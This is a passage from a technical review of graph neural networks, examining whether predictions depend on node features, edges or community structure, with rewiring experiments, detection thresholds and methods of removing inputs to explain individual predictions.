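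The feature-only network also needs as much tuning as the GNN, or the comparison will overstate what the graph contributes. Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, rechecked feature-only results from earlier work by tuning the network properly. Accuracy rose from 44.9 to 82.6 per cent on Computers and from 69.6 to 88.0 on Photo, close to the figures of Navarro and colleagues. On a network of physics co-authors it rose from 88.9 to 94.8, above nearly all the GNNs in the comparison. They took the GNN results from other papers without retuning them, which favours the feature-only network, but this doesn't affect the 38-point gain from tuning on Computers. They suspect that the features of such datasets already encode much of the graph, in which case a feature-only network uses graph information too.

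### How edges make a feature useful or harmful

The six-node example shows why one can't judge a feature apart from the graph. If the true classes are the two triangles, averaging over the graph corrects the one mistake the feature alone makes, on node 1. Now suppose node 1 belongs to class B instead. The feature alone is then perfect, and the averaging model gets node 1 wrong. Training could not fix this, because no classifier can tell nodes 1 and 2 apart after averaging. The two cases have the same feature values and edges, and differ only in how the labels line up with the edges.

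Navarro and colleagues make the same point for any two-layer GCN that averages, in a theorem on edges and feature relevance. They compare the network's representations with the ideal ones it would produce if every node had the mean features of its class and no edge joined different classes. The distance between the two is at most a constant, set by the network's weights and nonlinearity, times the sum of two terms. The first term grows with the number of edges between classes and with the overall size of the features. The second covers all pairs of nodes and multiplies the difference between each pair's features by the mismatch between two weights. One is the weight the pair would have in an average over a whole class, which is one divided by the class size if both nodes belong to it and zero otherwise. The other is the weight the network uses, which is one divided by the number of nodes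 it averages over if an edge joins the pair and zero otherwise.

When a feature separates the classes cleanly, two linked nodes of different classes have very different values and a nonzero mismatch, so every such edge adds to the possible error. The better the feature separates the classes, the more each of these edges adds. For a noisy feature, however, the graph can help. If the edges closely follow the classes, the mismatches are small, so large differences between feature values do little harm, even if the feature is unrelated to the labels. Where edges are sparse, the graph can't help in this way, and nodes of one class need similar features from the start.

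The theorem sets only an upper limit on the error, so a large value does not prove that the network performs badly.

A ranking experiment by Navarro and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They scored each feature by shuffling its values alone across the nodes and recording how much the current network's accuracy dropped. They then kept the top 2 per cent of Cora's features, about 29 words, and continued training. Accuracy was 79.19 per cent, compared with 85.83 per cent for all 1,433 words. Accuracy was only 66.83 per cent when they instead ranked the words by mutual information, which measures how strongly a feature and the label depend on each other, ignoring the graph. On the web pages, where the graph contributes little, mutual information was the second-best ranking, after their own.

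### Counting the predictions that need both sources

Overall accuracies do not show whether two networks succeed on the same nodes. Faber, Lu and Wattenhofer (2021) made an early attempt to measure this overlap in *Should Graph Neural Networks Use Features, Edges, Or Both?* They trained each model 100 times and counted a prediction as solved if the model got it right significantly more often than random guessing would. Their measure FandE ("features and edges") is the share of predictions solved by both a feature-only model and an edge-only model, and ForE ("features or edges") is the share solved by at least one of them.

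| Dataset | Features | Edges | FandE | ForE | Best GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.6% | 34.6% | 19.2% | 74.0% | 82.8% |
| PubMed | 69.3% | 40.7% | 24.6% | 85.4% | 77.9% |
| Photo | 77.7% | 28.6% | 17.2% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| Computer science co-authors | 92.4% | 13.6% | 12.9% | 93.2% | 93.3% |

On Cora, a GCN solved 70.4 per cent of the papers that neither simple model could solve, or about 18 per cent of all papers. For these papers, combining the features and the graph worked where neither did alone. But a GNN may also fail to use information in its inputs. On PubMed, the two simple models together solved more papers than the best GNN, and on CiteSeer, the GCN solved only 64.6 per cent of the papers that the edge-only model solved.

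The overlap of 17.2 per cent on Photo seems to contradict the figure of at least 78 per cent implied by the noise test. Part of the difference comes from counting solved predictions instead of average accuracy. Most of it probably comes from the edge-only model, because Faber and colleagues set every node's features to ones, which removed the identifying features that let a network learn which products are near each other. How much of a prediction the graph alone can explain therefore depends on what replaces the node features.

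In graph classification, combining features with the graph often helps less. Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) compared these sources systematically in *No Metric to Rule Them All*. They tuned three standard architectures separately on each of 13 datasets and on versions with empty, complete or random graphs, or with uninformative features, then tested whether the distributions of performance differed significantly. The original data beat every altered version on only three datasets. On the protein dataset Enzymes, networks did better with no edges, and on DD, another protein dataset, they did better with random edges. When altering the graph or the features makes no significant difference, Coupette and colleagues take this as a sign that the altered source adds no relevant information to the other. The results on PubMed should be read the same way.

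### Networks that use a graph they should ignore

It is tempting to think that a GNN will learn to disregard a useless graph. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, tested this with a network that has one set of weights for a node's own representation and another for the sum over its neighbours. Setting the neighbour weights to zero would switch the graph off. (The GCN has no such switch, because it applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours.)

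In their synthetic task, each graph had 20 nodes with random features and random edges, and the label depended only on the sum of the features. A network trained with the edges reached 94.5 per cent accuracy, and the same architecture trained without them reached 97.5. After training, the neighbour weights were larger than the own-node weights for every kind of graph except the empty one, so the network was using edges that had nothing to do with the label. On Enzymes, accuracy was 55.2 per cent with edges and 64.1 without. On Proteins, a second protein dataset, it was first 67.4 with edges and 74.1 without, but a later and larger set of runs gave 73.1 and 74.1, while the gap on Enzymes remained. The graph did help on other datasets, such as one of molecules tested against HIV.

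The reason is clearest for a one-layer linear network on graphs where every node has $r$ neighbours. The network adds up its outputs over all nodes. Each node's features $x_i$ therefore enter once through the node itself, with weights $w_1$, and $r$ times through its neighbours, with weights $w_2$:

$$f = (w_1 + r\,w_2)\cdot\sum_i x_i$$

Many pairs of $w_1$ and $w_2$ give the same output, including one with $w_2 = 0$. But when some setting of the weights can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Weight on the neighbours adds less to this sum for the same effect on the output, because it counts $r$ times. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that the solution has $w_2 = r\,w_1$. With five neighbours per node, the neighbour weights are therefore five times the own-node weights, even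 though the label does not depend on the edges.

This does no harm on the training graphs, but it does on a star, where the only edges connect one centre node to every other node. In a 20-node star, such a network gives the centre's features 16 times the weight of any other node's, although the true label depends equally on all nodes' features. In their experiment, a network trained on graphs with five neighbours per node was right every time on graphs with 10 or 15 neighbours per node, but only about three times in four on stars. They also prove that even with unlimited training data, a network can have an error of at least one quarter when the graphs change.

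The graph can therefore affect a network's output even when it is irrelevant to the label. An explanation that highlights edges in such a network is faithful, since changing them can change the output, but it would mislead a chemist who took those edges as evidence about the chemistry. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues advise always training a version on empty graphs as well, so that the user at least knows the network may be using an irrelevant graph.

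### What retraining leaves open

The five-network test compares different trained models, so its results describe the data and don't show what any one model used for a particular node. In the linear network above, a model with $w_2 = 0$ and one with $w_2 = r\,w_1$ can make the same predictions on every training graph, so comparing accuracies on those graphs cannot distinguish them.

The results also depend on the architecture, so a test on one GNN doesn't show whether others need the same features. Duong and colleagues shuffled the features of NELL, a graph of entities from a knowledge base. The score of GraphSAGE, a GNN that treats a node's own representation separately from its neighbours', fell from 0.637 to 0.085. The score of a simplified GCN barely changed, from 0.810 to 0.798, and that of a third network, DGI, rose from 0.691 to 0.818.

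*GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a visual tool that helps developers diagnose a GNN's errors by comparing its predictions, node by node, with those of a feature-only network and a GNN without features. If the GNN and the featureless GNN make the same mistake on a node and the feature-only network is right, misleading neighbours are a plausible cause. But two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, so developers still need to check this explanation on the GNN itself.

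Such a check keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the input. In the six-node model, removing every edge leaves each node with its own feature as its score. Node 1's score drops from 0.22 to −1, which moves it to class B, while the other five nodes keep their classes. Rearranging the feature values tests the features in the same way. The two 1s can be placed among the six nodes in 15 ways, and node 1 stays in class A in only three of them, when both 1s are in its own triangle. This model's prediction for node 1 therefore depends on both the edges and the placement of the feature values. An accuracy figure for the whole graph would not show that node 1 is the only node whose class changes without the edges.

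It helps to check the score as well as the class, and to try more than one replacement. For example, the linear network trained with five neighbours per node uses the graph, even though deleting every edge changes none of its predicted classes. The deletion shrinks each score to 1/26 of its former size, and rewiring the same nodes into a star changes many of the classes.

A fixed model may also perform worse on a random graph because it wasn't trained on one, whereas a retrained model can adapt. A random graph removes all of the real graph's structure at once, so a large drop in performance doesn't show whether the model relied on particular neighbours or on the communities around them.

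## Testing whether the prediction depends on community structure

A random graph destroys the communities along with everything else in the real graph. To test the communities separately, one can build two other substitute graphs. The first keeps each node's original number of edges but destroys the communities, and the second reproduces the communities but changes the numbers of edges. If accuracy drops much more on the first than on the second, the predictions depend on the communities or on something that disappears with them. Hussain and colleagues made this comparison on six real graphs.

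### Finding communities and comparing them with the labels

Few datasets come with a list of communities, so the first step is to detect them. Most common methods look for a division with high modularity, which Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, write as

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges, $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$, $k_ik_j/2m$ is the number of edges expected between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if both are in the same community and 0 otherwise.

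Finding the best division is intractable for large graphs, so Hussain and colleagues used a fast approximation, the Louvain method. It starts with every node in its own community. It then goes through the nodes repeatedly, moving each one to the neighbouring community that raises modularity most, until no move raises it further. Next it merges each community into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. On the six-node graph, it finds the two triangles and stops, because merging them would lower modularity from 0.36 to 0.

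The next step is to measure how well the communities predict the labels. Hussain and colleagues used the uncertainty coefficient,

$$U(L|C)=\frac{I(L;C)}{H(L)}$$

The entropy $H(L)$ measures the uncertainty about a randomly chosen node's label $L$. The mutual information $I(L;C)$ is how much this uncertainty falls once we know the node's community $C$. The coefficient is 1 if all nodes in each community share a label, and 0 if every community has the same mix of labels.

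If the true classes in the six-node graph match the two triangles, $U$ is 1. If node 1 instead belongs to class B, two of the six nodes are in class A and the class entropy is 0.918 bits. The right-hand triangle is all B, so knowing that a node is there removes all uncertainty about its class. The left-hand triangle contains two As and one B, which leaves 0.918 bits. On average half the uncertainty remains, so $U$ is 0.5.

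### Rewiring with and without the communities

The configuration model cuts every edge into two halves and joins the halves at random. Each node keeps its degree, but its neighbours can be any nodes in the graph. The stochastic block model draws every possible edge at random, using the density of edges inside each detected community and between each pair of communities as the probabilities. Nodes stay in their communities, but their degrees cluster around an average, so hubs disappear.

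| Substitute graph | Communities | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration model | destroyed | kept |
| Stochastic block model | kept | changed |
| Random graph | destroyed | changed |

The six-node graph is small enough to check every graph in which each node keeps its original degree. There are 54 of these, including the original, if we leave out graphs with doubled edges or links from a node to itself. With the features and the model unchanged, the model assigns node 1 to class A only in the original graph.

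The block model always reproduces both triangles, because all their edges exist and so have probability 1. Each of the nine possible edges between the triangles has probability 1/9. If exactly one of these edges appears, node 1 stays in class A in the six cases where the edge attaches to node 2 or node 3. In the other three cases, the edge attaches to node 1, and node 1's score falls to −0.08. Node 1's class therefore depends heavily on its triangle, but also on its position within the triangle.

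Rewiring the whole graph can also change node 1's neighbours, so a stricter test holds them fixed. Besides the original, five of the 54 graphs keep node 1 linked to nodes 2 and 3, and node 1's score is −0.17 in all five. Nodes 2 and 3 have the same features as before, but they no longer link to each other and they average in more of the negative values. The prediction therefore depends on the closed triangle as well as on the two neighbours.

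### What happened on real graphs

Hussain and colleagues tested five GNNs: the GCN; GraphSAGE; the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; SGC, a GCN without the nonlinearities; and APPNP, which makes a prediction from each node's features and then spreads it along the edges. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the features alone. They trained each GNN 2,000 times on each original graph, combining 100 random choices of training nodes with 20 sets of starting weights. On each kind of substitute, they trained it 5,000 times, spread over ten generated graphs. With 510,000 GNN trainings in all, a large difference is very unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of training nodes.

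Four of the six graphs were citation networks: CORA-ML, CiteSeer, PubMed and CORA-Full. All five GNNs clearly beat logistic regression on them. The GNNs' accuracy fell on every substitute graph, but much less on the block-model graphs than on the configuration-model graphs. A block-model graph preserves little about a paper's citations beyond the paper's community, so community membership must account for much of what the GNNs learn from the real graph. The uncertainty coefficient was high on the three citation networks for which Hussain and colleagues report it: 0.691 for CORA-ML, 0.647 for CiteSeer and 0.673 for PubMed.

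WebKB, a set of 859 university web pages, gave the opposite result. Its coefficient was 0.320, and logistic regression significantly outperformed every GNN. Accuracy was generally lowest on the block-model graphs, so keeping the communities seemed to reduce it, perhaps because the communities mix pages with different roles. But the accuracies on the real graph and its substitutes overlapped, so the evidence that communities lower accuracy here is weaker than the evidence that they raise it on the citation networks.

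The sixth graph links 2,134 Twitter users by retweets and labels each user as hateful or not. The graph helped little. The GCN and GraphSAGE beat logistic regression by a small margin, the GAT did not, and accuracy on the substitute graphs overlapped with accuracy on the real one. If a GNN flags one of these users, the user's connections may therefore not be the reason.

The coefficient is a rougher guide than these results suggest. The GNNs had a clear advantage on all four citation networks, but only three of them had a higher coefficient than Twitter. The exception, CORA-Full, has 67 labels. Communities can't remove more uncertainty about the labels than their own entropy, so $U$ may stay below 1 when there are fewer communities than labels, however well the two agree.

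Having few labelled nodes, by contrast, pushes the estimate up. If every labelled node were in a different community, $U$ would be 1 whatever the labels were. Hussain and colleagues provide a check on this by swapping the positions of a growing share of randomly chosen nodes in the block-model graphs and recomputing $U$. It fell and then levelled off on the citation and Twitter graphs, but was level from the start on WebKB, so the 0.320 there is about what arbitrary community memberships would give.

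They suggest that GNNs are unlikely to work if $U$ is below about 0.3 and likely to help if it is above about 0.7. For values in between, they suggest using the swapping test. All four coefficients above fall in this middle range, so the swapping test is needed for each of them.

### Communities or homophily

Rewiring with the configuration model destroys homophily as well as communities. If linked papers no longer share a topic, accuracy will drop whether or not communities matter in themselves. Hussain, Duricic and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects in *The interplay between communities and homophily in semi-supervised classification*. They tested six GNNs on four citation networks with high homophily and four graphs with low homophily, and changed each graph in four ways.

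| Intended change | Method | Accuracy, high homophily | Accuracy, low homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| More homophily | block model with the labels as blocks | rises | rises above features alone |
| Less homophily | configuration model on the whole graph | drops sharply | mostly unchanged |
| Looser communities | configuration model within each label | rises | no better than features alone |
| Tighter communities | block model with denser communities and fewer edges between them | drops, but mostly stays above features alone | about the same as with less homophily |

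Homophily influenced accuracy most, and communities mattered only where homophily was high. Surprisingly, accuracy rose when communities were loosened. Loosening them shuffled edges only among papers on the same topic, so homophily stayed the same while the small clusters inside each topic disappeared. Hussain and colleagues (2021) conclude that these clusters act as barriers to the spread of features. Papers on one narrow problem mostly exchange features with each other, so they take longer to become similar to the rest of their topic. In support, they found that a GCN's first layer already separated the topics better after the shuffle.

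The gain may also come from averaging over more varied papers, which cancels more of the noise even without any barrier. Random papers on the same topic vary more than a paper's real neighbours, which tend to be about the same narrow problem and use the same words. Better separation in the first layer fits both explanations.

Hussain and colleagues (2021) admit that nobody can change one property of a graph without affecting others. For example, tightening the communities lowered homophily on all four citation networks, so the drop in accuracy there may not be due to the communities. Their methods also couldn't produce a graph with high homophily and no community structure, which would have been the most informative case. If communities and labels coincide exactly, the share of edges that join nodes with the same label and the share that cross between communities add up to 1, so changing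 one changes the other. In the six-node graph, these shares are 6/7 and 1/7.

*Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) examines methods that add or move edges to relieve bottlenecks. It reports that on node-classification graphs, which had few bottlenecks to begin with, these methods often disrupted local structure and created new bottlenecks. A drop in accuracy after rewiring may partly reflect this damage.

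### How a network picks up community membership

Averaging carries community membership into the predictions because it removes differences between communities much more slowly than other differences among nodes. In the six-node model, any set of node values is a sum of six patterns, and each round of averaging multiplies each pattern by a fixed factor. The patterns are the eigenvectors of the averaging matrix $P$, and the factors are its eigenvalues. The pattern with the same value on all nodes doesn't shrink. The pattern that is positive on one triangle and negative on the other keeps 86 per cent of its size in each round, and none of the other four keeps more than 20 per cent. After two rounds, 74 per cent of the difference between the triangles is left, but at most 4 per cent of each of the other four patterns. The scores then consist almost entirely of an overall average and a contrast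 between the two communities.

The input features only need to contain some trace of this contrast, which random numbers almost always do and constant ones never do.

A more elaborate network can recover more than a rough grouping from the graph. In *Graph Neural Networks can Recover the Hidden Features*, Sato (2023) considers graphs in which each node has hidden features, such as a person's tastes, and an edge leads from one node to another exactly when their hidden features are close enough. Sato proves that some GNN can recover these features from the graph alone, to any chosen accuracy and with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the graph is large enough. The features can be recovered only up to rotation, reflection and shift, because these leave the edges unchanged.

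The proof builds such a network. An edge in a sparse region spans a longer distance in the hidden space than one in a crowded region, so counting steps along edges can be misleading. In one of Sato's examples, a point is 21 steps from one node and 18 from another, although the first node is closer in the hidden space. The network therefore simulates a random walk and uses its long-run behaviour to estimate how crowded each region is, and so how long its edges are. It then computes distances to a set of landmark nodes, reconstructs a map of the landmarks from the distances between them, and gives every other node the coordinates of the nearest landmark.

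Several conditions have to hold:

- The hidden features come independently from one smooth distribution, with positive density throughout a bounded convex region.
- The distance at which nodes link shrinks as the graph grows, but slowly enough that degrees keep increasing.
- The long-run frequencies of the random walk vary smoothly across the graph.
- The network receives each node's degree, the size of the graph and unique identifiers for the randomly chosen landmarks, since it could not otherwise tell nodes apart.

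The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training may not find them. In Sato's experiments, the purpose-built network recovered the hidden features well, while standard three-layer GNNs picked up some clusters but not the full arrangement. Sato also removed the words from Cora and trained a logistic regression on features the purpose-built network recovered from the citations. The regression reached 67.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.2 per cent for the synthetic inputs alone. An explanation that covers only the entries of $X$ could therefore miss most of what such a network uses.

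### When features and graph are each too weak alone

The contextual stochastic block model makes it possible to say exactly when a graph and its features contain enough information to find the groups. It is a random graph with planted groups and noisy features, and its designer controls the strength of both signals. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025), in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks*, use a version with two groups of roughly equal size. Node $i$ has a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1. When the average degree $d$ is much smaller than the number of nodes $N$, the model is approximately

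$$\Pr(i\text{ links to }j)=\frac{d+\lambda\sqrt{d}\,y_iy_j}{N},\qquad x_i=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{N}}\,y_i\,u+\text{noise}$$

The vector $u$ is a random direction shared by all nodes, and the features of the two groups shift slightly in opposite directions along $u$. The graph signal has strength $\lambda^2$, and the feature signal has strength $\mu^2/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the number of nodes divided by the number of features.

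Duranthon and Zdeborová cite earlier proofs that, with no labels known, the groups in a very large graph are detectable when

$$\lambda^2+\frac{\mu^2}{\gamma}>1$$

Below this threshold, no method can learn anything about the groups. Above it, some methods can do better than guessing.

Suppose the graph signal and the feature signal each have strength 0.6, in an undirected graph with 10,000 nodes, 2,500 features and an average degree of 30. A node then has about 17 neighbours in its own group and 13 in the other. Group membership typically shifts each feature by little more than 1 per cent of the noise. Each signal alone is below the detection threshold, but their combined strength is 1.2, so the groups become detectable.

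Removing either source loses all of this success, so crediting each source with the loss its removal causes would count the whole success twice. On the Photo dataset, by contrast, removing either source caused little loss.

The threshold limits what any method can do, and a GNN may fall short of that limit. Duranthon and Zdeborová derived the accuracy of a simple linear GCN with one set of trained weights and any number of rounds of aggregation. They compared it with the best accuracy any method could reach, usually with 10 per cent of the labels known, which allows better-than-chance predictions even below the threshold. One round left a large gap. More rounds narrowed it if each node also kept more of its own current value as the number of rounds grew. When the GCN was tuned this way and the graph was made symmetric, its accuracy came within a few percentage points of the optimum over a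 wide range of signals.

The GCN was still far from the optimum when the graph signal was weak and the feature signal was strong. In that case, the features of the unlabelled nodes already form a recognisable pattern, but the GCN misses part of it because it learns how to use the features only from labelled nodes.

Unless nodes keep more of their own value as rounds are added, the features eventually stop affecting the network's predictions, which then match those from the main pattern in the graph alone. These predictions are about 87 per cent accurate at $\lambda=1.5$ and no better than chance at $\lambda=0.7$. Over-smoothing leaves community information here because Duranthon and Zdeborová first subtract the average edge density, which removes the constant pattern that dominates in the six-node model. Accuracy peaks at an intermediate amount of aggregation, so two networks on either side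 of the peak can be equally accurate even though one relies more on features and the other more on communities.

Averaging can also help because it cancels noise. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar, 2026), a survey, presents a result showing that one GCN layer can label every node correctly even when the groups' features overlap too much for any linear classifier to separate. The result applies to graphs in which degrees grow faster than the squared logarithm of the number of nodes and links within groups are clearly more common than links between them.

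However, that result uses weights chosen by hand, and Duranthon and Zdeborová's GCN is linear. Shi, Pan and colleagues (2024) derived exact errors for similarly simple networks in *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, and found that their analysis also described large practical GNNs qualitatively. Ayday and colleagues list the error of a trained nonlinear GNN on sparse graphs of this kind as an open problem, so nobody has proved how close the GNNs in everyday use come to the optimum.

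### Community effects in explanations of one prediction

A community's effect is spread over many edges that can replace one another, so deleting a single edge may barely change the prediction. In a larger version of the example, the graph has two separate communities of 50 nodes, and each node is linked to every other node in its community. In the first community, the target node has the feature −1 and the other 49 nodes have 1. Every node in the second community has −1. After two rounds of averaging, the target's score is 0.96.

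| Change to the graph | Target's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Delete any one edge in its community | changes by less than 0.0001 |
| Delete a random half of its community's edges | about 0.92 |
| Delete all of its community's edges | −1 |
| Rewire both communities together, keeping degrees | about −0.03 |

Deleting all 1,225 of the community's edges together lowers the score by 1.96, but the effects of deleting them one at a time add up to only 0.04. An attribution based on single deletions would therefore miss 98 per cent of the effect. Single edges matter much more in the six-node graph because a triangle has only three edges. Deleting edge 1–2 lowers node 1's score to exactly 0.

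Real communities are less uniform than this, and an edge can matter a great deal if it is one of the few connecting two parts of the graph. Some indirect evidence suggests that real communities can survive the loss of individual edges. Manatova and colleagues tried to hide communities from GNNs that search for them without labels, by deleting edges inside a community and adding edges to the outside. The GNNs still easily found communities that had few outside links or had features unlike those around them. Changing features as well as edges hid communities at least as well as changing edges alone, so the features partly duplicate the information in the edges. However, the study measured whether a GNN could recover a whole community, not how one node's predicted label responds to one missing edge.

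One way to avoid the problem is to treat the community as a single input, as the explainer GECo does when it scores whole communities. The rewiring experiments support this in general but don't show that it is right for a particular node, because they report average accuracy. If rewiring corrects 5 per cent of the predictions and makes another 10 per cent wrong, accuracy drops by only 5 points although 15 per cent of the predictions have changed. *Graph Cascades* (2026), which proposes its own rewiring method, therefore counts the corrected and the newly wrong predictions separately. These counts still leave out nodes whose predicted label stays the same while the reasons for it change.

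A GNN's predictions for different nodes in the same graph may also rely on different sources. Unlike an ordinary GNN, the model in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks* (Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi, 2026) has a learned weight for each node that can be inspected. This weight sets how far the model keeps the node's features or replaces them with information from the graph.

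To test one prediction of a trained GNN, one can keep the weights fixed, generate many graphs from both the configuration model and the block model, and compare the target node's scores. Repeating the test with the target's neighbours and their features fixed helps to separate their effect from that of the wider community. If the scores stay close to the original whenever the community is intact and move away whenever it isn't, that is good evidence that the prediction depends on the community. This evidence is less conclusive than the same result in the six-node model, because the network wasn't trained on the generated graphs. The result also depends on how the communities were detected, since another method could assign a node near a boundary to a different community.

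## Removing inputs to see what the prediction needed

To test whether a prediction needed a neighbour, one can remove the neighbour, run the trained network again with the same weights and compare the outputs. But a neighbour supplies features, has edges and takes part in other nodes' averages, and one can remove any of these without the others. In the six-node model, four common ways of removing node 2 give node 1 four different scores.

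### Four ways to remove one neighbour

The table shows the weight that each node's feature has in node 1's score after each change.

| Change | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 1's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11/36 | 11/36 | 11/36 | 3/36 | 0.22 |
| Set node 2's feature to 0 | 11/36 | 11/36 | 11/36 | 3/36 | −0.08 |
| Set node 2's feature to the graph's mean | 11/36 | 11/36 | 11/36 | 3/36 | −0.19 |
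| Cut edge 1–2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Delete node 2 | 5/12 | none | 5/12 | 2/12 | −0.17 |

As shown earlier, setting node 2's feature to 0 removes its contribution of 11/36 and leaves a score of −3/36, or −0.08. Another option is to replace the feature with the graph's mean, which is −1/3 because two nodes have 1 and four have −1. Node 2 then contributes 11/36 × (−1/3), and the score is −20/108, or −0.19.

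Cutting the edge 1–2 also changes the averaging weights. Node 1 averages over only itself and node 3, so each counts for 1/2 instead of 1/3. In round one, node 1 averages −1 and 1 to get 0, and node 3 gets 0 as before, so node 1's final score is 0. Node 2 still has a weight of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, because its feature reaches node 3 in round one and node 1 in round two. Node 4's weight rises from 3/36 to 1/8, because node 1 now depends more on node 3, which also averages over node 4.

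Deleting node 2 also removes its influence on node 1 through node 3. Node 3 then averages −1, 1 and −1 to get −1/3, node 1 gets 0, and the average of the two is −1/6, or about −0.17. Cutting both of node 2's edges has the same effect on node 1.

Each removal tests something different. Setting the feature to 0 shows what the score would be if node 2 kept its place in the graph but added nothing to the sum. Using the mean shows what the model would predict if it had node 2's edges but only a typical value for its feature. Cutting the edge shows whether node 1's prediction depended on its direct link to node 2, and deleting the node shows what would happen if node 2 had never been in the data. In a network of bank accounts, these last two would test the effect of one transaction and of one customer.

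The baseline is the value that replaces a removed feature, and it can determine the predicted class. If the baseline is the mean over node 1's own triangle, which is 1/3, node 1's score is 2/108, or about 0.02, and node 1 stays in class A.

Removed features are usually set to 0, and a network may predict the original class even when every feature is 0. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) tested this with two-layer networks on citation data. With all features set to 0, a GCN still predicted the original class for 22 per cent of the papers sampled from Cora and 36 per cent of those from PubMed. For these papers, an explanation that selects nothing would pass a test that only checks whether the predicted class stays the same when everything outside the explanation is set to 0.

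### Deleting an edge or silencing it

Even "cut the edge" has two meanings. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish structural deletion, which removes the edge and recomputes all averaging or attention weights, from message suppression, which keeps the old weights and replaces the edge's messages with zeros. In the six-node graph, the two have these effects on node 1:

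| Edge | Score if deleted | Score if silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1–3 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 3–4 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

These differences are small, but the difference for node 3's score is larger. Silencing the edge 1–2 leaves that score at 1/24, because node 1 no longer receives a 1, node 2 no longer receives a −1, and the two changes cancel. Deleting the edge triples the score to 1/8, because node 2 then averages two 1s and its value rises from 1/3 to 1, while node 1's value falls only from 1/3 to 0.

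Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and silencing always agree in networks that add up messages with fixed weights, such as the graph isomorphism network. They can disagree in GCNs and attention networks, where removing one message changes the weights on the others. To measure the effect in practice, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges once by each kind of removal, then removed the top-ranked edges, up to half of the graph, in both ways. The two removals gave the same results for graph isomorphism networks on all nine datasets. In nine of 11 combinations of a dataset with a GCN or an attention network, removing each ranking's top edges lowered the target class's score more when they were removed in the way used to rank them. One explanation method can therefore seem better than another only because it removes edges the same way the evaluator does. Di Mauro and colleagues don't say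 that either removal is correct, but they recommend that researchers state which one they use.

Neither kind can test how a missing edge affects the prediction. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) describes graphs whose predicted class changes only when someone adds an edge or alters a feature. Node 5 in the example is such a case. No set of deletions can raise its score from −5/6 to above −2/3, but changing the features of nodes 5 and 6 to 1 moves it to class A.

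### Inputs unlike the training data

The six-node model does the same arithmetic on any graph, but a trained network has learned only from its training graphs, and a graph with parts removed may resemble none of them. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that deleting a few atoms or bonds from a molecule can break the rules on how many bonds an atom forms. It also describes a network that classifies graphs by the motif they contain. When the network was given the house-shaped motif that defines the class "House" and nothing else, it assigned that class a probability of only 0.21.

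The network may recognise houses but handle a graph containing only a house poorly, or it may never have relied on the house alone. The output alone isn't enough to tell which is right. *GInX-Eval* (2023) reports the same difficulty with toxic molecules. Explanation methods picked out valid toxic structures, but the model classified them as non-toxic, and its representations of them were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The study concludes that one cannot tell whether the fragments misled the model or the model's criteria for toxicity differ from those of human experts.

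Part of the problem may come from how explanation methods remove edges. Many multiply each message by a mask value between 0 and 1, which makes the message smaller as well as less informative. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, measure the size of the messages in a layer by their mean squared length. If edge $e$ carries a share $\eta_e$ of the total and has mask value $\rho_e$, then in the first masked layer the fraction left is

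$$1-\sum_e(1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

For instance, halving the messages on edges that carry 40 per cent of the total squared message size leaves 70 per cent of that total. In their experiments, the gap between the masked messages' size and their normal size grew from layer to layer, even when the mask came from the known correct explanation, so a bad choice of edges was not the cause. Messages in later layers don't always shrink, however. Silencing edge 3–4 in the six-node model raises the mean squared message in round two from 0.37 to 0.41, because values of opposite sign no longer cancel.

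### Replacement values, sampling and retraining

Funke and colleagues' method, Zorro, keeps the inputs under test, replaces every other feature value with a random value of the same feature from the dataset, and records how often the predicted class stays the same. In the example, a random replacement for node 2's feature is 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so node 1's score is either 0.22 or −0.39. Because the model is linear, the average score is −0.19, the same as with the mean baseline. But random replacement also reveals that node 1 stays in class A a third of the time, and it avoids the mean baseline's value of −1/3, which no node has.

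If we keep only node 2's feature and draw the others at random, node 1 stays in class A with probability 5/9. If we keep the features of both nodes 2 and 3, node 1 always stays in class A, because their joint contribution of 22/36 outweighs anything nodes 1 and 4 can contribute. These two neighbours are enough to explain the class in Zorro's sense, and node 1's own feature isn't needed.

This approach takes more computation. Zorro uses 100 random draws for each candidate, and on a synthetic graph it took 7 to 15 seconds per node, compared with 0.3 seconds for GNNExplainer. Drawing each value separately can also produce unlikely combinations, such as a paper that mixes words from unrelated fields. Zorro replaces only features, so it does not test the edges.

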